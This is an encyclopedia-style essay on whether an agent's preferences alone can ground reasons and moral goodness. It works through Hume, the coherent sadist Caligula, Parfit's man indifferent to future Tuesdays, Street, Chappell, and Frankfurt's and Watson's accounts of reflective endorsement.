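# Whether an agent's preferences alone can ground moral goodness, and the problem of arbitrary values

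## What it means to ground moral goodness in preferences

Subjectivism is a family of views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Subjectivists hold that an agent's preferences, or similar attitudes, determine what that agent has reason to do and what is valuable relative to that agent. An agent here is anyone who can act to achieve goals. Most versions of subjectivism draw on Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Subjectivism's main opponents are moral realists, who think some things are good or bad regardless of how anyone feels about them.

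A persistent worry about subjectivism is that preferences vary between people, and could vary far more, so a morality based on them would be based on something arbitrary. How bad that would be depends on what preferences are meant to support, and the word "good" doesn't distinguish between several possible answers.

### Preferences, reasons and grounds

To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They concern value rather than fact, they belong to someone, and they always compare one thing with another. For example, "Ana prefers tea to coffee" describes how Ana ranks the two drinks, while "Tea is better than coffee" ranks them without mentioning anyone.

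Some preferences depend on others. A woman's choice between a load of wood and a crate of bricks will depend on whether she wants to get warm or build a wall. If she wants the wood for a fire, her preference for it is instrumental, meaning that she ranks it higher as a means. Her preference for being warm over being cold may well be intrinsic, meaning that she ranks those outcomes for their own sake. If she learns that the wood is too damp to burn, she will stop wanting it but still want to be warm.

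Philosophers and economists disagree about what sort of mental state a preference is, and the answer matters to subjectivists. Daniel Hausman takes preferences in economics to be judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this account. If preferring warmth were just judging warmth to be better, the preference could hardly make warmth better, because the judgment would have to be about a betterness that was already there. A subjectivist therefore needs preferences to be something like caring or wanting, which does not presuppose the value it is meant to explain.

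A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone at the table is a reason to keep quiet. Whether you ought to tell it depends on which reason outweighs the other. Normative reasons differ from the considerations that people actually act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her husband's profits explain her decision, but they are not a reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax. The resulting fall in child obesity is such a reason. Preferences certainly help to explain behaviour, but subjectivists make the stronger claim that they also determine what counts in favour of what.

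"Determine" here means ground, and to ground something is to make it the case without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers on a picket line. Their employer's earlier decision about deductions and benefits caused the strike, but they are striking in virtue of the fact that they are picketing, together with further facts, such as that they work for the company. The best-known question of this kind is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether someone is pious because the gods love them or whether the gods love them because they are pious. Berker (2015) argues that questions of priority in ethics are generally questions about grounding. In Ana's case, the question is whether kindness is valuable relative to her because she prefers it, as a subjectivist holds, or whether she prefers it because it is valuable.

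A subjectivist can say that Ana's reason to help her sister is simply that her sister is in pain. Ana's caring makes the pain count as a reason for her, but it is not itself one of her reasons. The view therefore doesn't imply that she helps in order to satisfy a preference of her own, though it is easily misread that way. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, uses a chess comparison borrowed from Wlodek Rabinowicz to explain the distinction. A rook may take a queen because no piece stands between them, but this fact about the board permits the capture only because the conventions of chess let rooks move that way. Her sister's pain corresponds to the open file, and Ana's caring corresponds to the conventions.

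### Good for someone, a reason for someone, morally good

Preferences might ground what is good for an agent (what makes that agent's life go better), what the agent has reason to do, or what is morally good. Arguments in this area often start from a claim about one of these and draw a conclusion about another.

Suppose a baker called Martin wants a rival's shop to burn down. He wants this for its own sake, and would want it even if he were never to hear of the fire. Someone might reason that because Martin prefers the fire, it would be good from his point of view, so he has a reason to start it, and so it would be good if he did. Each of these steps needs a further assumption, even though each claim sounds like a mild restatement of the one before.

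"Good from his point of view" means only that Martin ranks the fire higher. The fire may not do him any good, and it is hard to see how it could if he never hears of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people expect someone's welfare to be a matter of that person's own life, while preferences also range over other people, social justice and traditions. The step to "he has a reason" requires a theory of reasons, such as subjectivism. The last step, to "morally good", requires a further premise, for instance that whatever an agent has reason to do is morally good, and a subjectivist can reject it.

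If Martin had wanted his rival to prosper, the same argument would have been just as bad, but no one would have objected. This mistake is probably so common because most examples in ethics feature people with decent preferences, which make the conclusion look right however it was reached.

### Egoism, approval and the general happiness

A preference belongs to the person who has it but need not be about that person, so subjectivism differs from egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good. On the subjectivist account, a father who wants his daughter to flourish for her own sake has a reason to help her that does not depend on his own satisfaction. Hume lists benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures" and observes that people often knowingly act against their own interest. He thinks that choosing one's total ruin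 to spare a stranger the least uneasiness is no more contrary to reason than choosing the reverse. He also thinks that resentment can make an injured man want his enemy to suffer, apart from any advantage to himself, so subjectivism allows for disinterested malice as much as disinterested kindness.

Subjectivism, as defined here, is a theory of what makes things good, not of what moral sentences mean. The bonds between its atoms make a bowl brittle, yet people called bowls brittle for centuries without meaning anything about atoms. Likewise, a speaker's preferences could make charity valuable relative to that speaker even if the sentence "charity is good" doesn't describe them. On one theory of what the sentence means, it reports that the speaker approves of charity. On another, expressivism, it expresses the approval without describing anything, as a cheer does. The reporting theory is also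 called "subjectivism", and Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, mentions it in that sense. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that theory should have a different name.

Preference utilitarianism is a moral theory on which the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Martin's wish for a fire and his rival's wish to keep the shop both count, and the result binds Martin whether or not he cares about other people's preferences. A subjectivist, by contrast, considers only Martin's preferences in deciding what he has reason to do. The two views also answer different questions. Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that "Only the satisfaction of preferences is intrinsically valuable" is an evaluative claim. Neither subjectivism nor its denial commits anyone to accepting or rejecting that claim, so a moral realist could be a preference utilitarian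 and a subjectivist could find the theory repellent.

### The case for subjectivism

The traditional argument starts with Hume's claim that reasoning works in two ways, by demonstration, as in mathematics, and by tracing causes and effects in experience. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know how much he owes. People who know about causes can tell which actions lead to which results, but this knowledge doesn't move them to act if they are indifferent to the results. Hume infers that reason alone can neither produce nor oppose an impulse to act.

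Hume also argues that a passion cannot be false because it does not represent anything. Anger no more represents a fact than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. One can call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistake, either a belief in something that does not exist or a poor choice of means. Without such a mistake, Hume says, even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason.

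Later Humeans also allow preferences to be criticized as inconsistent. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, can trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. She then has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. But this criticism concerns only how preferences fit together, so it would not apply to someone whose preferences were horrible but consistent.

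Critics dispute the first step of this argument. The essay *Moral Motivation*, for example, defends the view that reason itself sometimes produces moral judgments, and that these can motivate and justify actions without any desire. Humeans usually answer that beliefs and desires have different functions, so a belief is defective if it doesn't match the world, but a desire that the world doesn't match is only unsatisfied.

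Even if the Humeans are right that reason cannot condemn Martin's wish for a fire, it does not follow that the wish gives him a reason to light one. Perhaps wants alone give nobody reasons for anything. The Humeans need a separate argument to show that they do. (Scholars also dispute whether Hume himself held the theory of reasons now named after him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) notes.)

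Part of the motivation for grounding moral goodness in preferences is doubt that values exist apart from anyone who values. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) questions the view that truths about reasons are necessary and independent of minds, as the truths of arithmetic seem to be. Unlike truths of arithmetic, truths about reasons concern what particular people should do, and the reasons have weights suited to the choices those people face. He doubts that a structure that doesn't depend on creatures like us would contain reasons already weighted for our problems.

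One of his critics, Yifan Sun, gives an everyday example. A man has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting the call, but not while she is napping. Sun thinks an objectivist can accept this by saying that, necessarily, anyone in the man's situation has that reason. Jurjako asks why the reason is this man's and not a stranger's, and thinks the natural answer is that he cares about his mother. If she had treated him badly and damaged his life, he might have no reason to call.

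The example supports Jurjako's view less than he suggests. The son's feelings and the mother's conduct change together across his two versions, so the case cannot show which of them gives the son his reason. A better test would be a son who feels nothing for a mother who was good to him. Many people would say he still has some reason to pick up the telephone, and the objectivist can explain that more easily. Sun also asks why the explanation may stop at caring if it may not stop at a basic truth about reasons. Jurjako replies only that his view is simple and makes it unsurprising that people have reasons that come from what they care about deeply. That is an advantage, but it falls well short of refuting the alternative.

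The remaining support comes from the idea that a person's reasons should be able to motivate that person. When two friends argue over whether to eat at a restaurant with enormous onion rings and terrible parking, each consideration motivates them to some degree, and it would be odd if it didn't. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who did most to develop this idea, held that a reason must be capable of explaining what someone does. His example is Owen Wingrave, a young man from a family with a tradition of military service. If nothing in Owen's motives responds to that tradition, then on Williams's view it gives him no reason to enlist.

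The argument usually has two premises. The first is that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it could motivate that person, and the second is that nobody can be motivated without a desire. The conclusion is that there are no reasons without desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the weakness in the word "could". If it means that a person would be motivated if they were rational or virtuous, the first premise is plausible, but the conclusion about their actual desires does not follow, because a rational or virtuous version of them might have desires they lack. If it means that the person's existing motives could move them, the conclusion follows, but only because it was already assumed in the first premise.

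So the argument will not persuade anyone who denies that reasons depend on existing motives, but it does show what such an objectivist has to accept. On the objectivist's view, a person might think clearly, know all the facts, remain entirely unmoved by some consideration, and still be ignoring a reason. Some philosophers accept this without discomfort, but subjectivists find it hard to see what the word "reason" would then add.

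### Actual and idealised preferences

The simplest version of the view looks to the preferences that people now have:

> An agent has a reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it would serve an intrinsic preference the agent has.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because he wants to dance and there will be dancing there. A friend who doesn't want to dance, and wants nothing else the party offers, has no reason to go.

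The restriction to intrinsic preferences takes care of simple mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and who takes the petrol in front of him for gin, wants to drink what is in the glass, but drinking it would not get him what he is after. Other cases are harder. A student may want, for its own sake, to be a surgeon, without ever having seen an operation, and a week in an operating theatre would cure him of the wish. It seems doubtful that he has much reason to apply to medical school today. Cases like his lead many subjectivists to look past actual preferences:

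> An agent has a reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it would serve an intrinsic preference the agent would have after some improvement, such as becoming fully informed or coherent.

This view is called idealising subjectivism. Jurjako defends a closely related view, on which a fact is a reason for someone to act just when that person, in conditions where they are rational, is disposed to act on it. Both views yield a matching account of value, on which an outcome is valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent intrinsically prefers it or would do so under idealised conditions.

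The words "and because" distinguish subjectivism from realism. A realist might agree that fully informed people would prefer what is good, because they would know that it is good. The subjectivist holds that it is good because they would prefer it, so there is no independent goodness for the improved preferences to match.

Neither formula mentions other people. Both give someone who loves her neighbours plenty of reasons to help them, but an agent's preferences may be unrelated to other people's welfare, or opposed to it. Philosophers have long imagined a coherent sadist, who wants others to suffer for its own sake and makes no error of fact or consistency. Whether everyone has good reason to do as morality requires is an old question for any theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is especially difficult for theories that base reasons on desires. Such theories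 need to explain what reason an agent has to care about others if her preferences include no concern for them.

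## The argument from the coherent sadist

Critics of subjectivism use the coherent sadist in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If reasons and value depend only on an agent's preferences, then an agent with coherent and informed preferences has reason to satisfy them.
2. An agent could coherently, and with full information, prefer that others suffer.
3. So if reasons and value depend only on preferences, that agent would have reason to torture people.
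4. No one has reason to torture people for fun.
5. So preferences alone do not ground reasons or moral goodness.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of subjectivism, which places no limit on what the agent may prefer. The premise covers means as well as ends. The philosopher Sharon Street, who has developed one of the most detailed versions of subjectivism, imagines a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only do so by plane. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that, on Street's view, the woman still has a reason to take the plane. By the same principle, a sadist who needs a soundproof cellar has a reason to build one, even if he has never thought of it.

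Premise 4 could mean that the sadist has no reason at all to torture anyone, or only that he has no conclusive reason, meaning one that outweighs all reasons against torturing. The argument needs only the weaker claim. On a subjectivist view, the sadist's reason to torture is conclusive because he has no competing preference that would give him a reason not to.

This matters because some opponents of subjectivism may have to grant the sadist a slight reason to torture. Chappell (2021) notes in *Parfit's Ethics*, an introduction to the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, that on any plausible objective view happiness is one of the things that matter. A sadist who enjoys torturing people gets some happiness from it, so an objectivist who counts all happiness would have to say he has a small reason to do it, though his victims' agony far outweighs that reason. This complication arises because the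 sadist tortures "for fun". It is simpler to imagine one who gets no enjoyment from the suffering he wants, just as Martin the baker wanted his rival's shop to burn down even if he never heard of the fire.

As with Martin's fire, a claim about reasons does not settle what is morally good, so the critic has to repeat the argument for moral goodness. If the sadist's preferences determined what is morally good, his victims' agony would be morally good, and it isn't. A subjectivist can reply that the agony is valuable only relative to the sadist. That reply is consistent, but it is an account of value relative to an agent and does not yet explain moral goodness.

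### Why the sadist can be coherent

Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible, so supporting it doesn't require finding an actual coherent sadist. An example from decision theory supports it. Suppose a victim's suffering is 10 in outcome A, 5 in outcome B and 0 in outcome C. The sadist's utility, a number that represents how highly he ranks an outcome, equals the victim's suffering. A kind agent ranks the outcomes in the reverse order.

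| Outcome | Victim's suffering | Sadist's utility | Kind agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents rank gambles by their expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 to the sadist and −6 to the kind agent. The sadist would choose this gamble over B for certain, and the kind agent would not.

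Decision theorists usually test the coherence of such preferences against four axioms, which the sadist's preferences satisfy:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. The sadist values each gamble at some number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal.
- **Transitivity.** An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. This holds because a number larger than a second number is also larger than anything the second exceeds. Nobody could lead the sadist round a circle of losing trades, as happened to the stamp collector.
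- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. For the sadist, an even chance of A or C is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then the agent also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and otherwise Z to one that gives Y with probability *p* and otherwise Z. The expected utilities of the two gambles differ by *p* times the difference between X and Y, so whenever *p* is above zero the first gamble is worth more.

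The kind agent's utilities all have the opposite sign, so every comparison is reversed, and the same checks succeed. This holds whatever numbers are chosen. If a ranking satisfies these axioms, so does its exact reverse, because each axiom still holds when "better" and "worse" are swapped. Nobody can therefore use the axioms to show that the sadist is incoherent without showing that the kind agent is too.

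The axioms leave open whether clear thinking and full information would change what the sadist wants. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a form of idealising subjectivism that appeals to the desires people would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Critics say the theory wrongly includes some desires that are irrational in themselves. A defender might answer that nobody thinking clearly would have such desires. Parfit asks whether this is a definition or a prediction. If "thinking clearly" excludes the bad desires by definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are bad, and so has conceded the objection. If it is a prediction, it would be hard to check. Even if it came true, Parfit thinks, a complete theory of rationality should determine whether such desires would be irrational, instead of relying on nobody having them.

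Anyone who says that a clear-thinking person could not be a sadist faces the same dilemma. It also isn't obvious which facts would change a sadist's preferences, since learning exactly how much electric shocks hurt would show him that they are a good way to get what he wants.

### From Hume's finger to Caligula

Writers usually trace the coherent sadist to Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. But that man is not a sadist, because he wants to avoid the scratch and doesn't care what happens to the world. Hume's remark about an injured man's resentment comes closer to describing a sadist.

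Hume also claims less than subjectivists do today. He writes that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion that rests on no mistake, but people tend to remember only that it cannot condemn one. That claim is close to premise 2. Later Humeans added premise 1, which would give the man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger a reason to let the world be destroyed.

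The modern version of the case is the ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* cites, among others, Gibbard (1999), whose *Morality as consistency in living* discusses lectures by the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard thinks that certain moral judgments are true from every possible agent's point of view, so one possible agent who was both cruel and fully coherent would be a counterexample. The mere possibility of such a Caligula therefore threatens Kantians. He also threatens Humeans, because he has reasons that seem monstrous.

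Street made Caligula a standard example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a paper about what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. She is a Humean constructivist: she thinks reasons follow from an agent's own evaluative standpoint, and that having a standpoint does not by itself commit anyone to morality. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for an agent to do something just when the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. Street works with judgments about reasons instead of preferences, but the argument against her has the same structure. If Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people, and none of his other judgments counts against it, then he has that reason. Guardo reports that Street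 accepts this and thinks such an agent is entirely possible.

Street's theory gives grounds for criticising a great deal of ordinary cruelty. In one of her examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to lead a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street holds that the judgment about a long life wins, because it supports and is supported by far more of what the woman cares about. The same could be true of a man who decides in a rage that he should break his brother's arm. His affection for his brother probably goes deeper than the rage, and if so, by his own values he should not do it, whereas Caligula has no deeper values that oppose his cruelty.

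Philosophers prefer an invented emperor, Caligula, to a real villain because a real villain's actions might conflict with what he really wants. The essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* recalls a conversation with a subjectivist who thought that the Nazis were wrong by their own standards, because they really wanted physical and emotional security and pursued it in a very confused way. She may have been right, but it would be strange if we had to establish this before we could condemn genocide. Philosophers stipulate that Caligula has no such conflict. The essay also considers an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and grants that it may be too alien for ordinary judgments of right and wrong to apply, but Caligula is human enough for people to feel sure that what he does is wrong.

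Descriptions of Caligula vary. In *Subjectivism and moral authority* he wants only to maximise the suffering of others. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about another of Street's papers, describes someone with a consistent set of values that happens to include torturing children. The single goal suits the argument better, because Caligula then wants nothing that could outweigh his cruelty. Someone with several values is easier to imagine as a person, but a subjectivist can then hope to find another value that conflicts with the torture.

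### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Moral horror at the sadist makes it hard to tell whether people think he is irrational or only wicked. Parfit's best-known example avoids this difficulty because its strange preference harms only the man who has it.

Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a conventional name for part of the calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday-Indifference and judges it irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

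Parfit adds some less bizarre cases. One man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year and half as much about everything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now. Another is greatly concerned for people who live within a mile of his home and hardly concerned for anyone else. He gives generously after a flood three-quarters of a mile away and nothing after one a mile and a quarter away. Each man draws a line where nothing about the suffering changes.

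If Parfit is right, preferences can be irrational without any mistake about facts or means, so Hume was wrong. It doesn't follow that subjectivism is wrong. Chappell points out that a rule against arbitrary distinctions only governs how desires fit together. A subjectivist can add this rule to the requirements of coherence and still hold that any desire could be rational if it fit with the agent's other desires.

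The addition wouldn't rule out every sadist. One who wanted everyone to suffer, near or far, on every day and himself included, would draw no arbitrary lines. Chappell makes the corresponding point about the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. He could become consistent by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, but he would then be in a worse state. Chappell concludes that people must also respond to what actually merits concern. Parfit later argued separately against subjectivism from the claim that everyone has reason to avoid future agony.

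Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes Street's defence of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Street thinks we can imagine him in two ways. Perhaps his preferences change at midnight, so that his Monday self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self bitterly regrets the plot and tries to undo it. Or perhaps his indifference is constant, and he doesn't mind the pain even while he is in it. Street calls this second man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy no longer seems obviously irrational.

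Chappell objects that Indy differs from the man in the original example because his detachment doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he could notice that he had stopped minding the pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, and his preferences may be a response to that difference rather than to the day.

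To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience. Indy can have intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday so that his detachment never starts, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about Tuesday suffering but had never experienced any before. If he chooses the intense suffering, he really is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, and Chappell thinks he then looks as irrational as Parfit's man did at the start.

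This is a good objection to Street's way of making the case palatable. Street similarly argues that Caligula would seem less troubling if people imagined him in full detail, and the same objection may apply, since someone who becomes easier to accept as details are added may no longer be the person the argument was about. But Chappell's final verdict rests on intuition, and a Humean who doesn't share it can say that a man who chooses the worse Tuesday has made no mistake by his own standards. Neither side denies that such a man could exist, which helps the argument because it needs coherent eccentrics to be possible.

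In Parfit's own description, the man cares normally about his pain throughout each Tuesday, which fits the version with warring selves. Chappell sets that version aside because it raises the further question of whether the man on Monday is doing something morally objectionable to the man on Tuesday. That version does make the case less pure, since the Monday self treats the Tuesday self much as a callous person treats a stranger.

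### The sadist and the indifferent agent

A callous person raises a different problem from a cruel one. Suppose a man walks past a pond where a child is drowning. He could pull the child out without sacrificing anything. He knows this and has no wish to see the child drown, but he doesn't care what happens. Subjectivism seems to imply that he has no reason to help.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* borrows two labels for these complaints from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Under subjectivism, the sadist has too many reasons, because he has a reason to torture that he should lack, and the man at the pond has too few, because he lacks a reason to help that he should have. The argument against subjectivism also works for the man at the pond, with small changes. Premise 2 becomes that someone could be coherently indifferent to other people's suffering, and premise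 4 becomes that anyone who can save a child at no cost has some reason to do so. The indifferent man's coherence is even easier to establish than the sadist's. He gives outcomes A, B and C a utility of 0 each, and ranking all outcomes equally cannot violate any of the four axioms.

A reply that works for one of these agents may fail for the other. A subjectivist might say that certain preferences, such as cruel ones, provide no reasons. That would address the sadist but not the man at the pond, who has no cruel preference to disqualify and needs a reason that none of his preferences supplies.

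Parfit's alternative to the simpler desire-based theories, the Critical Present-aim Theory, treats the two problems separately. On this theory, some desires are irrational in themselves, and a wholly irrational desire does not directly provide any reason for acting. Some desires may also be rationally required, and a person who lacks one still has a reason to do what would fulfil it. If concern for others were required, the man at the pond would have a reason to save the child whatever he felt. Parfit says that someone who accepts his theory could claim that it is required, but in 1984 he left the question open. He said only that a person with no concern for others is "deplorable", and that this lack of concern may not be irrational.

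His position has the odd consequence that a man who is generous to everyone within a mile of his home is irrational, while a man who cares about nobody may not be. If the generous man stopped caring about his neighbours, his pattern of concern would no longer be irrational, but more people would go without help. On this account, rationality is a poor guide to who is the better person.

Indifference is probably the more pressing problem in practice. Very few people want strangers to suffer for its own sake, but almost everyone is close to indifferent to many strangers, so a subjectivist can't dismiss the indifferent agent as a fantasy. But more people will agree that nobody has conclusive reason to torture than that everybody has reason to rescue. Critics who want premise 4 to be as secure as possible therefore tend to choose the sadist, even though the example is more fanciful.

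### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Critics often sum up these cases by saying that subjectivism makes morality arbitrary. "Arbitrary" has at least three senses here, and only one is central to the argument.

A preference may be arbitrary in that the agent has no further reason for it. All intrinsic preferences are like this to some extent, and it is often harmless. Parfit loves cold showers and others hate them, and he thinks neither preference can be irrational. He also quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who, for no reason, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this an excellent whim. Parfit objects to the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays because he treats two similar pains very differently for no reason. Neither a lover of cold showers nor a sadist who wants everyone to suffer equally does this, so if there is something wrong with the sadist's wish, the lack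 of a further reason for it can't be the whole explanation.

A preference may also be arbitrary in the sense that only one agent has it. But being unusual doesn't seem to be what is wrong with Caligula's taste for torture. A wish for parsley on the moon is at least as unusual, and it isn't wrong in the same way. Torture would also be no better if a virus turned everyone into a sadist.

Finally, a preference may be arbitrary in that people could have lacked it, even if they all have it. Street accepts that reasons are contingent in this way. In a passage that Guardo quotes, she writes that similarities in human beings' reasons ultimately depend on "the existence of a shared human nature". If human nature had been different, people's reasons would have been different too.

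Whether a preference is widely shared, whether it could have been different, and whether there is a further reason for it are separate questions. Parents' love for their children is very widely shared, yet most parents would be puzzled if asked what they love their children for, and there could have been a species of intelligent animals that laid its eggs and left. Hardly anyone collects tram tickets, but a man who does might have a good further reason, such as that his mother drove a tram.

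Premise 2 of the argument from the coherent sadist requires only that a sadist is possible, so it could be true even if every living person hated cruelty. Subjectivism would then give everyone alive some reason to oppose torture, and many Humeans think we should ask no more of morality. Their critics want a morality that would still hold if people had different preferences.

### Which premise to deny

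*Objectivity and Truth* uses Caligula to distinguish the main positions. Kantians say that he could not exist, so they deny premise 2. Humeans say that he could exist and could have a reason to torture, so they deny premise 4. Realists say that he could exist and would be wrong to act on his values, so they accept the conclusion.

Kantians deny that a coherent sadist is possible because they believe that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing other people. Some defenders of idealised preferences deny it for a different reason. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, expects fully informed and coherent agents to converge on the same intrinsic preferences, so a sadist who kept his cruel wishes would have to be missing some fact or be inconsistent in some way.

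Philosophers who appeal to reflective endorsement revise premise 1. They hold that a coherent preference gives an agent a reason only if the agent approves of it after reflection. On this view, a man who is disgusted by his own cruelty gets no reason from his cruel preferences. But if a sadist is pleased to be one, these philosophers must also argue that his approval could not survive reflection, which disputes premise 2 as well.

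Those who appeal to impartiality reject the assumption behind premise 1 that only the agent's own preferences matter. Caligula's victims have strong preferences too. They agree with the critics that Caligula's preferences don't settle what is good, but still hold that goodness depends on what people prefer. Their view, like preference utilitarianism, is no longer a form of subjectivism.

Humean constructivists such as Street grant that the sadist is possible and has a reason to torture, but try to show that this is less terrible than it sounds. Realists have the simplest answer, which is that Caligula is wrong about what matters. But they need a standard to judge him by, and *Subjectivism and moral authority* observes that it must be something other than coherence or factual accuracy.

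## Reflective endorsement of one's own desires

People sometimes want things they wish they didn't want. Helen lost a promotion to her colleague Simon, and she now wants him to be miserable, though she doesn't expect to gain anything from it. She would be pleased to hear that his marriage was failing, and she is ashamed of this. If a pill would rid her of the wish, she would take it.

On the simplest version of subjectivism, Helen has a reason to make Simon miserable, because she has an intrinsic desire that he should be. (To desire something is to prefer having it to not having it.) This seems wrong even by subjectivist standards, since Helen herself rejects the desire. One reply is to count fewer desires:

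> An agent has a reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it would serve an intrinsic desire that the agent approves of on reflection.

The appeal to reflective endorsement looks like a promising way to deal with cruelty, because cruel desires often embarrass the people who have them. Whether it also works for Caligula, who is not embarrassed, depends on what it is to approve of a desire and why approval should have any authority over the desire.

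### Three addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack other desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if he wishes he didn't want it, he also has a second-order desire. Frankfurt is writing about free will, not reasons for action, but he gives the best-known account of what it is for a person to side with one of their desires.

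Someone who wants to have a desire may want only to feel it, or may also want it to determine what he does. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might even keep it out of reach. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work does want that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Nobody can have one without already having the first-order desire, because a desire he lacks can't move him to act.

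Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may be just as torn, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which desire should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he could not have refrained.

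Helen is in the position of the unwilling addict. But imagine a second Helen, with the same history and the same wish, who is proud of that wish. She thinks people who forgive are weak, and she likes being someone colleagues are careful not to cross. When she notices her anger fading, she rereads the email announcing Simon's promotion to bring it back. If reasons come only from desires that people want to be moved by, the ashamed Helen has no reason to harm Simon, but the proud Helen does.

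Frankfurt allows for people like the proud Helen, remarking that some are naturally and effortlessly moved "by nastiness when they want to be nasty". In a footnote he adds that a second-order volition need not express a moral view. It may be capricious, and he sees no essential restriction on the grounds for forming one. This is harmless in a theory of free will, which aims to describe whether a desire is the person's own, but it matters a good deal if the same volitions are supposed to settle what people have reason to do.

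The reply also doesn't help with the man who walks past the drowning child, because it only disqualifies desires, and he lacks the desire to help. He might wish that he cared, as the doctor wishes to feel the craving, and a generous subjectivist could let that wish ground a reason. But a man who doesn't care about the child may also have no wish to care.

### Watson's objection

The ashamed Helen wants Simon to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Both are desires, and the first may well be stronger, so it isn't obvious why the second should decide what she has reason to do.

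Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects to Frankfurt that someone could be a wanton about second-order desires. They could have several that conflict and not care which prevails. They might also have a third-order desire for one of them to prevail, but they could be equally indifferent about that desire. Watson says that adding higher-order desires to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

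Frankfurt had seen that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever. He thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, leaving no further question. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work need not ask whether he wants to want this. Watson replies that if being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, the commitment gives the desire its special status and the hierarchy is irrelevant, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

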